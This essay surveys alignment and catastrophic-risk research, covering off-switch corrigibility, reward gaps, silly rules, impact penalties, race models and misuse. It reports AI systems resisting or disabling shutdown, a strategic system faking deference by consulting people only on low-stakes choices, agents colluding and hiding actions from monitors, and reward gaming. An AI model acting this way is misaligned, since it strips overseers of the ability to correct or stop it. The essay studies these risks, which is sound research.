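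In Carey's game, a safe plan is worth 1 and a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the person's values. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. The robot has a 90% chance of having the correct formula. In the other 10% of cases, the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. The table shows what happens if the person always gives the right advice.

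| Robot's formula | θ | Probability | Robot's choice | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky plan | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe plan | 1 |
| Wrong sign | 0 | 5% | Risky plan | 2 |
| Wrong sign | 1 | 5% | Risky plan | −50 |

With perfect code, the game would be worth 1.5 on average. With the possible bug, it is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.1 − 2.5 = −1.05, so the person would be better off without the robot.

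An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, as the off-switch paper recommends, but it values the risky plan at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1. Both are better than stopping, so nothing the person does can give it a reason to stop. A wrong prior (the robot's starting probabilities) can have the same effect. A robot with the correct formula that gave θ = 1 zero probability would treat every order to stop as a mistake by the person. Uncertainty therefore protects people only if the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers.

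Carey then looked at a robot that has to obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates. The person can tell it to take the safe plan and shut it down if it starts the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty robot earns 0, for an average of 0.9. However, this works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the person can press the button, because a faulty robot will avoid it if it can.

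Simple repairs fail too. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut itself down even when it is working properly. A subtler repair, "utility indifference", gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for example by letting the robot use the button's hardware for something else. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, which would work even if the rest of the system were full of errors. The robot would also need an incentive to keep the module. He thought such a system could feasibly be described within CIRL, so his objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

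In 2019 OpenAI researchers reported that they had accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while training a language model. The model then learned to write the sexually explicit text they had told human raters to rate poorly.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, funded Carey. His paper doesn't mention extinction, and its faulty robot would ignore the person whether she stood to lose 50 or 5. The size of the loss affects only whether the robot is worth using. With his probabilities, the average outcome of using it becomes negative once the possible loss exceeds 29. A medical device or a power station could cause a rare loss that large relative to its everyday benefit.

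Researchers who do focus on extinction have used the result. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites it in a discussion that compares an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities and manipulation to avoid being fired. The underlying theory is still developing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot that assumes a person acts as if she were alone. It shows that, however rational she is, the robot can't become certain of her goal from her best action if that action would also be best for a different goal.

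### Contracts with gaps

Economists have long studied how an employer can get an employee to act in the employer's interests without being able to specify everything in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this research to explain why designers so often give AI systems the wrong reward. AIES published the paper in 2019, in a session on social science models for AI that also included a paper on theories of parenting.

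A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance, and almost no real contract does. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't intend it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the reasons contracts have gaps with the reasons reward functions do.

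| Contracts | Reward functions |
|---|---|
| People can't foresee every circumstance | Designers can't foresee every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering is costly |
| Courts can't verify some facts | No known method can learn some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| One side hides information to gain an advantage | An advanced system might hide information to keep its reward |

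If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. For the same reason, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car worse at accommodating other drivers, so its designers may get better driving overall by rewarding speed less.

The paper mainly argues that unwritten obligations fill the gaps in a person's contract but not in a robot's reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A person whose contract covered only carrying boxes would still walk around the vase. She knows she could lose money or her job if she broke it, and she would probably feel guilty. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

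Designers can't simply add a rule against breaking things. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about a broken vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems will have to predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They distinguished this from learning one person's preferences, since norms come from how a group behaves together.

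The comparison is imperfect because employees have interests of their own and bargain over their contracts, while designers choose a robot's reward. A court can also fine an employee, and other employers can refuse to hire her, but these penalties are hard to apply to a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognised these differences and suggested that designers build in something like guilt, a penalty the system assigns to actions it predicts people will condemn. But a system that reads a community's set of norms "whatever its content" may learn to enforce unjust ones, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't explain whose norms should apply when communities disagree.

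The argument about vases doesn't depend on a catastrophe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discussed "strongly strategic" systems separately, which might rewrite their own rewards, alter their hardware or manipulate people. They cited Bostrom but called their suggestions speculative, because nobody knew whether such systems would exist. One was to treat a system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of alignment, since a badly aligned system loses more when people overrule it. They noted that a clever system could fake this by asking only about decisions where it had little to lose.

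They also classed bias in hiring algorithms as an alignment problem, because an employer wants a system that selects for ability, not race or gender. This gave fairness researchers a reason to read the paper, and value alignment has become the topic on which the safety and ethics communities meet most. The problem of gaps still comes up in recent work. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how Anthropic, in the constitution for its models, weighs clear rules, which are predictable but can't anticipate everything, against judgement, which adapts better to new situations.

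### Rules with no obvious purpose

To predict a community's norms, a system needs a model of how norms work. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which AIES also published in 2019, distinguishes important rules from "silly" ones. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people, while obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, has no direct material benefit for anyone else.

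Their main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. An AI system that learned only the useful steps of arrow-making would skip much of this, and the Awá would notice, because they mock the one man who makes long arrows with bright feathers. Such rules are "silly" only in the sense that they have no practical function, and they can matter deeply to the people who follow them.

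Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield built a model to show why groups might benefit from silly rules. Members meet in pairs, with one as the possible victim of a broken rule and the other as a bystander. Some members, the punishers, always act against rule-breakers when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. If an important rule applies, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the group are punishers. If a silly rule applies, the victim neither gains nor loses anything but still learns whether the bystander would punish.

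This information is most useful to someone who is unsure about the group, such as a newcomer. In the model, a confident member starts as if she had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and an unsure member as if she had seen 1.2 and 0.8. Both expect 60% of the group to be punishers. If each then meets two non-punishers, the confident member's estimate falls only to 58%, but the unsure member's falls to 30%, and she may leave a group that was worth staying in. If 90% of encounters involve silly rules, only one in ten has anything at stake for her, so she can form a better estimate before losing much.

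The simulations used groups of 100 members. When 60% of members were punishers but everyone had become unsure of this, about 75% of groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which was better for their members because staying did them more harm than good. These benefits disappear if the rules are burdensome. When members were already confident and punishers had to give up more to show that they would punish, groups with many silly rules were more likely to shrink or collapse.

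The main lesson for AI is that a system shouldn't treat every enforced rule as equally important. In an emergency, it should break a dress code before it breaks a safety rule. The paper also raises the possibility that if many machines, such as self-driving cars on a motorway, ignore silly rules, people could find it harder to tell whether the important rules still hold.

None of this involves catastrophic risk. The model's main weakness is that it leaves out the burden on people who must obey the rule, since possible rule-breakers aren't members of the group. One of the paper's examples is a requirement to wear a head covering in public, and many ethics researchers would want to know how that burdens the wearer.

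McKane Andrus, one of the three authors, was also involved in both communities, and co-wrote a paper on justice and measurement in machine learning for the same meeting. Other researchers have since extended the idea of silly rules beyond the original model. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) tested it with agents that learn by trial and error. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 norms, constructed to be absent from training data, to test whether language models can learn a community's rules from its conversations.

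### Keeping other options open

The vase problem also has a more mechanical solution that doesn't require a robot to understand norms. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assumed that designers will give a robot the wrong reward and correct it later. The correction is useless if the robot has already done something irreversible. They therefore penalised the robot for changing its ability to achieve other goals, reasoning that a robot that can still achieve many goals can probably still achieve the right one. AIES published the paper in 2020, after an earlier version appeared at an AI safety workshop.

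The designers give the robot a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal i, the robot estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could expect to collect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal. It compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The robot then maximises an adjusted reward:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

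Here R is the reward the designers wrote and λ sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose there are two extra goals, on which the robot could score 10 and 6 if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would reduce the 10 to 4 and leave the 6 unchanged. The penalty is 6, and dividing it by 16 (10 + 6) gives 0.375. At the paper's usual λ of 0.67, the push lowers the robot's reward by about 0.25, a quarter of the reward for finishing its task.

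Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a grid of squares. In one, the agent shuts down after two steps, before it can reach its goal, unless it disables an off switch. A standard agent disabled the switch, but the agent with the penalty left it alone and shut down without finishing its task, which was the best possible outcome. The penalty discouraged disabling the switch because an agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so staying on would greatly change what it could achieve.

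A version that penalised only decreases in the agent's options disabled the off switch, because doing so increases those options compared with being off. A version that looked only one step ahead also disabled it, because the shutdown was more than one step away. In a simplified calculation with the paper's settings, looking one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing staying on with being off would give 250. The full version passed all five tests, but it could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world.

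Turner and colleagues cited Carey's result as a reason to prefer their method, which doesn't need correct assumptions about human rewards. But it needs a fairly accurate model of the world, and Carey had shown that errors in such a model can also make a system ignore people. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a system driving a car on a motorway.

The paper's examples are broken factory equipment and injured workers, and it doesn't mention extinction. Its funders were the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had sponsored the first AIES, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre. A forum post about the same experiments, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, explains the results in terms of power, and Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the paper. The formula is the same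 whichever concern motivates it, so an AIES reader could accept it as a way to protect factory equipment without believing that AI might seize power.

The follow-up research appeared at a machine-learning conference. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used one random extra goal to reduce side effects in much larger simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts caution during use to give statistical guarantees about how often bad outcomes occur.

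### Whose values?

By 2024, "alignment" at AIES usually meant training language models to behave well. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. dblp's *AIES 2024* (2024) lists several papers on how such models handle values, including one by Anne Arzberger and colleagues on why it is difficult in practice to align models with "situated human values" using RLHF.

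*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023), which AIES published in 2024, made the broader criticism that AI companies practise moral absolutism by treating their own values as correct everywhere. Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher who co-edited that year's proceedings, connected this to "coloniality", the domination that remains after colonial rule formally ends. Colonial governments suppressed local moral traditions, and in his view companies do something similar when they train a model on one set of principles and don't let communities change it.

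His alternative draws on Hindu philosophy, especially *viśeṣa-dharma*, the idea that right conduct depends on the person and the situation. Telling the truth is a general duty, for example, but a doctor may lie to protect a patient from shock. Companies, by contrast, start from Western theories of universal principles and train models on explicit instructions. This excludes moral knowledge that people express through stories, dance or ritual.

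Varshney also proposed a technical design in which a company would release its model openly and communities would train small add-ons for it, since few of them could afford to change the whole model. A controller would then choose which add-ons to use in each context. Jacaranda Health, a health organisation working in East Africa, had already trained Meta's open Llama 2 model on Swahili text to answer questions about health and agriculture. But researchers hadn't yet tested such a controller with large language models, and there were no standard tests for harms specific to one context.

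Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, Varshney thought that no fixed list of values could work everywhere. They wanted machines to infer a community's norms, while he wanted to let communities set those norms themselves. Both approaches have trouble with communities that treat some of their members badly. Varshney acknowledged that critics of Hindu society point to caste and patriarchy, and he cited a defence of the tradition as something people can reinvent. That may be true of the philosophy, but it leaves open the question of who gets to train the add-on.

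Openness also makes misuse easier. People who can add their own values to a model can also remove its refusals, and Varshney himself cited an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. He responded to worries about dangerous open models by citing a 2023 policy brief that described the added risk as negligible, and by calling such arguments paternalistic. This answer is reasonable when the dispute is about which moral views a chatbot should express, but much weaker when the model could help someone make a nerve agent, because the victims would have had no say in how the model was trained.

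Extinction appears only in the conclusion, where Varshney wrote that his approach could also produce systems that don't lead humanity to extinction, "as remote a possibility as that seems". His argument doesn't depend on this remark. He also reported that an earlier draft had drawn criticism both for being polemical and for not being committed enough to dismantling power. This shows that the paper was contentious, but he didn't identify the critics, so it's unclear how AIES reviewers saw it.

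### Alignment papers in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers address similar concerns with experiments. "Steerable Pluralism", by Jadie Adams and colleagues, one of the AIES abstracts published by AAAI (2025), argues that RLHF reduces people's preferences to a single score and therefore reflects only the average user. Their system compares possible answers on several attributes to adapt to what an individual user values. This addresses part of Varshney's complaint without relying on his account of colonialism, and has no apparent connection to catastrophe.

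Saad Alqithami's paper from the same year is more closely related to loss of control. It describes a system that monitors a network of AI agents for harmful patterns and adjusts the agents' goals when it finds them. In simulations with up to 100 agents, Alqithami reported that these interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested. These harms are economic, but similar monitoring might be useful if agents began to coordinate against their operators. Detecting that would be harder, because the agents might try to hide their actions.

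For 2026, the Technical University of Munich's announcement *The ii group has two papers accepted at the 9th AAAI/ACM Conference* describes two relevant papers. In "Follow the Norm", Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues trained three open models on examples of people following or breaking norms of fairness. The models trained on norm-breaking examples chose norm-breaking actions and justified them by self-interest, whereas the original models had appealed to safety. Instructions from the operator could suppress this behaviour or bring it out. The result is relevant to a central worry in AI safety, that a model can behave well under one set of instructions and badly under another.

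"Follow the Norm" is also related to interpretability, the study of why models behave as they do. In AI safety, the term usually refers to research on the computations inside a model. AIES has a longer tradition of explaining automated decisions to the people who use them or are subject to them, and its 2019 session on norms included two such papers alongside the one on silly rules. Nguyen and colleagues traced models' written reasons back to the norms in their training data. This is useful for an audit, but a model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision.

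The other Munich paper, "No One to Blame", is about systems for which nobody can be held accountable, however good the standards or transparency. Nguyen and colleagues used the research literature and 27 expert interviews to write 20 diagnostic questions, and found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The abstract doesn't mention catastrophe, and a high score on their own checklist doesn't show that OpenClaw is dangerous. But Carey's shutdown module would need someone to maintain it and decide when to use it, and a system with no accountable operator may have no one to do either.

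## How has catastrophic risk been presented as arms race, misuse or concentrated power?

The alignment papers at AIES are mostly about what a machine might do against its makers' wishes. Other accepted papers focus on the danger of what people do with AI. Rivals may neglect safety in their hurry to get ahead, attackers may use AI to cause harm, or a few companies or governments may gain power that nobody can take back.

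Researchers who worry about extinction study these dangers too. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treated malicious use as a catastrophic risk in its own right and warned that severe misuse could destabilise society, making other disasters more likely. A conference paper on racing or misuse can therefore either express the worry about extinction in terms that an economist or lawyer can check, or replace it with a smaller problem, depending on details such as who bears the loss in its model and which harms it omits.

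### Race talk and real races

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the AI race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. Together, these risks include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They were writing when industry labs were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

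Separating talk of a race from a real race is useful because the talk can do damage before anyone races. A government that believes it is behind may drop a safety rule or refuse a treaty, even if its rival has done nothing. The remedies also differ, since slowing a real race takes agreements that governments can enforce, whereas researchers can change how they talk about AI without such agreements. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the research community a role in changing that talk and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

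Race talk has since become much more common in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, technology companies have used the supposed race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. The article quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His claim is as alarming as warnings about extinction, but it supports the opposite policy. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, has published a collection of essays against treating AI as a contest that only one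 country can win.

### Why cutting corners pays

*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) describes the race to build artificial general intelligence as a game between two teams. Building it takes a fixed number of steps. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which costs money and slows it down, or ignores them. Both teams earn some income from products along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize. If the winner ignored precautions, it may cause a disaster and lose everything it gained.

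Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps. Product income is 10 a round, and precautions cost 1 a round. A team that ignores precautions moves 1.5 times as fast and is never caught, but it has a 60% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The table shows a team's average earnings per round.

| | Rival follows precautions | Rival ignores precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Team follows precautions | 54 | 3 |
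| Team ignores precautions | 62.4 | 32 |

Two careful teams finish together. Each gets half the prize, worth 50 a round, and half the product income, and pays 1 for precautions, which leaves 54. A reckless team facing a careful one finishes in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 a round to it, and it takes 6 of the 10 in product income. It keeps these gains only 40% of the time, but its average is 0.4 × 156 = 62.4, still more than the 54 that each of two careful teams gets. The careful team gets the other 4 in product income, which leaves 3 after precautions.

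A team therefore earns more by ignoring precautions, whatever its rival does. Both teams end up with 32 when they could have had 54 if both had taken precautions, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections have a limited effect because a team that is caught loses its product income for that round but can still win the prize. Even if inspectors caught it in every round, a team that ignored precautions against a careful rival would earn 60. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player, often sustains cooperation in repeated games. It fails here because a team that plays it falls behind in the first round and never catches up. That team earns about 5 a round, while its reckless rival earns 62.

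Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 teams that tended to imitate the more successful ones. The larger the prize, the wider the range of disaster risks at which reckless teams took over. The researchers concluded that governance has to affect how fast teams can develop AI. Most of the paper is a plan for studying how to do this. For example, careful teams could refuse to share knowledge with reckless ones, or an institution could reward compliance at first and switch to punishment once most teams comply.

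The model keeps the central point of the safety argument, that competition can push developers into risks none of them wants. Han and colleagues also said that competitors might accept more existential risk to go faster. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the first AIES, funded them. But the disaster in their game is mild. It only takes away the winner's gains, and the loser keeps its income.

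If a disaster also reduced the winner's payoff by 100 a round, as a crude stand-in for the threat to its own survival, ignoring precautions against a careful rival would yield only 2.4. A rational team would instead take precautions, which would yield 54. Developers might still race because they doubted the danger or expected a rival to cause the disaster anyway. Their beliefs would then drive the race as much as the prize would, and Han and colleagues planned to model teams that misjudge the risk.

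Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, worked out when safety rules would help in a race that ends soon. If reckless teams move s times as fast as careful ones, teams do better on average if they all take care, as long as the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But teams that imitate one another end up taking care only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps between the two thresholds, because teams race there even though they would all gain from taking care.

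Han and colleagues called a risk of disaster below 33% the "innovation zone", where they expected safety rules to reduce social welfare, measured as the players' average payoff. Most of the people at risk of extinction aren't developers, so someone worried about extinction would hardly accept a 30% chance of disaster because developers gain on average. Han and colleagues found that the thresholds stay the same if the racing teams share the setback. Regulation helps over a wider range of risks when more teams are racing, because a single reckless team can beat all the careful ones. They even found conditions in long races under which policymakers should encourage risk-taking.

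Research on AI races has grown since. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the AIES paper. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the profit-sharing promise to such a race, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main finding in its title. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as an already familiar mechanism and concentrates on measuring it. In one of the models it reviews, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms race indefinitely when the risk is low but can't when it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities.

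### A safety rule that backfires

Commercial pressure can also weaken safety between companies that work together. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose AI system, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a use such as medical screening. This is one of the papers that EAAMO accepted as non-archival. The game runs as follows:

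1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the system to some level of safety.
4. The specialist raises that level further or leaves it as it is.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the companies share it.

If either company walks away, both get nothing. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. The table uses the paper's numbers and assumes that the companies split the revenue evenly.

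| Minimum safety | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. If a rule requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because it knows the specialist will do all the safety work needed to comply. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule, and nearly all the profit goes to the generalist. With a weaker minimum of 0.4, the generalist would again invest nothing, and final safety would be a fifth lower than without the rule.

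Laufer and colleagues proved that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. They also proved that suitable minimums for both companies make both richer and the product safer. The companies can't achieve this by private agreement, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised. A law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

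The result is a good argument against regulating only the uses of AI, a popular approach among people who find general-purpose risk too speculative. It is less clear how well the result applies to catastrophe. Laufer and colleagues represented every harm, from stereotyping to physical injury, by one safety number, and they assumed that safer products earn more. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a pandemic that would mostly kill other people. If the generalist would have invested nothing in safety anyway, the rule cannot backfire by reducing that investment. Laufer and colleagues also assumed that the specialist can make up for whatever safety work the generalist skips. That is plausible for offensive language, but a hospital software company could do very little about an AI model that had learned to resist shutdown.

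### Does publishing research help attackers?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or fake product reviews. It then released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker before they tell the public. Critics of the delay also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders need to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

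Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether lessons from computer security apply to AI. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it otherwise. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a paper but not to have made the discovery themselves. Releasing code also helps less skilled attackers, and releasing a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

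Researchers often defend publishing a result by arguing that someone else would soon do so anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this argument and wanted researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to make.

Publication helps defenders if it leads them to an effective solution that they can distribute cheaply. Software flaws usually meet this test, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete solution was to replace the lock system in each building. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have been worse, because a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

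Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI misuse exploits are often more like flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix, than flaws in software, because AI can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People can't easily stop recognising each other by voice, and the habit is useful. Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking for fake voices could mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so their conclusion isn't a general case for secrecy.

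The framework covers dangers of any size, so an ethics researcher and a biosecurity expert could both use it. Its comparisons include pandemic viruses and nuclear weapons, and its list of AI misuses runs from drone attacks to facial recognition aimed at vulnerable groups and algorithms that amplify bias. However, Shevlane and Dafoe set aside accidents and wider effects such as military instability. An appendix extends the argument to careless users and mentions, in parentheses, defects so serious that even cautious users would be harmed. This is the closest the paper comes to discussing loss of control, and the suggested remedy, fixing the technology before publishing it, assumes that researchers know how to fix it.

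### Can it, how well, and does anyone?

By 2024 governments were setting up institutes to test AI for dangerous uses, but the evidence was scattered across studies that measured different things. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), published at AIES, sorts this evidence by whether it addresses a question of plausibility, performance or observed use (PPOu).

Plausibility means that a system can do the harmful task at all, even once. Performance is how well it does the task compared with the alternatives, taking into account cost, reliability and ease of use. Observed use is what people actually do with the system. In a fairly harmless example, someone could use a language model to fake thousands of letters from voters to politicians and make a minor cause look popular.

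A company could test plausibility by asking "red-teamers", people who try to misuse a system to find its weaknesses, to get one convincing letter out of the model. Such a letter would settle the question, but if the testers failed, a better prompt or some extra training might still produce one. Goldstein and Sastry called this the capability elicitation problem. They suggested a safety margin, so that testers would count a model as capable if it came close.

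As evidence of performance, they cited an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. An interest group might still prefer to pay people or copy a template, so a full assessment would also compare the costs.

The experiment can't show how people actually use the system, because researchers sent the letters. That would take evidence from AI companies' monitoring, journalists or incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry proposed asking who uses the system, for what exactly, and how often. Investigators who expected a foreign government to flood legislators with letters might instead find local lobbyists using the model to decide which legislators to write to. Similarly, American officials in the 1980s feared that public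 encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

Policymakers often hear that a misuse of AI is plausible and assume that AI would perform well at it. In 2023 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest possible pandemic pathogens, and the study drew wide attention although it hadn't tested whether the chatbots were more useful than a search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Goldstein worked, published a short version of the framework to help policymakers judge such claims.

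The framework is better suited to frequent harms than to catastrophic ones. Companies can learn from a record of thousands of fake letters and adjust their safeguards. If an attack could kill millions, the first observed use might be the catastrophe, so the decision has to rest on evidence from the plausibility and performance stages, which least resembles the real world. Researchers also can't ethically give a terrorist group a model to see what happens. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledged these limits. They also acknowledged that AI companies know best how to draw out a model's abilities but have commercial reasons not to test them too thoroughly. (Sastry worked at OpenAI.) The framework covers deliberate misuse, not harm that a model causes without anyone intending it.

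### Who ends up in control

Concentrated power can itself be an existential catastrophe if it is worldwide and permanent. Han and colleagues touched on a milder version when they noted that openness might stop a small group from monopolising AI's benefits. More recent AIES papers examine in detail who holds power over AI, but they generally don't present the outcome as catastrophic.

At AIES 2024, Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins mapped where large cloud companies offer computing power for AI. They distinguished a "Compute North" of countries that host chips suited to training advanced models, a "Compute South" of countries whose chips are better suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" of countries with no public cloud AI chips. Governments can regulate computers on their own territory more easily than those abroad, so countries in the desert may have little say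 over AI that affects their citizens. The map leaves out chips that companies and governments keep for their own use.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues treated this inequality as a matter of governance and geopolitics, but it also bears on catastrophic risk. Some safety researchers want to control dangerous AI through the chips it needs, which would give the most influence to the states that already host those chips.

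At the same conference, Kevin Wei and colleagues presented interviews with 17 policy experts about regulatory capture by AI companies, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. The experts worried mainly about absent or weak regulation and about rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them said companies could achieve capture through agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers take up. Capture could make a catastrophe more likely by weakening safety rules, but it would also weaken rules on discrimination or privacy, and the paper doesn't single out extreme risk. Yew and Judge's EAAMO paper on the language of AI safety is part of the same debate.

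*Democratising AI*, a 2023 AIES paper that revisits the Windfall Clause, distinguishes wider use and development of AI from wider sharing of its profits and governance. A company can let millions of people use its model without giving any of them a say in how it is governed. At AIES in 2022, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen described AI's effects on power relations as a possible existential risk factor.

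Calling concentrated power an existential catastrophe requires explaining why elections, courts, rival states or revolts could never reverse it. A map of cloud computing can't show this, since countries can build data centres, and neither can interviews about lobbying. The researchers who produced this work set out to study inequality and influence, so it would be unfair to say they replaced the extreme risk with a lesser one. But anyone who counts their papers as research on catastrophic risk has to supply the argument that the concentration of power would be permanent.

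### Remedies that conflict

Racing, misuse and concentrated power are distinct enough dangers to call for different policies on openness, so a policymaker who hears about only one may make another worse. Fear of misuse is a reason to withhold powerful models, but this leaves them in the hands of a few companies, so fear of concentrated power is a reason to release them. Han and colleagues thought that sharing safety methods would probably help everyone, but that sharing code and scientific results could speed up the race.

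The policies also differ in how well they would work against loss of control. Slowing a race would give researchers more time to solve alignment, so the race papers capture that concern fairly well, even though their models understate the size of the disaster. Keeping an AI system away from criminals wouldn't stop it from resisting its own developer, so research on misuse covers only part of the original concern, and research on alignment is still needed.

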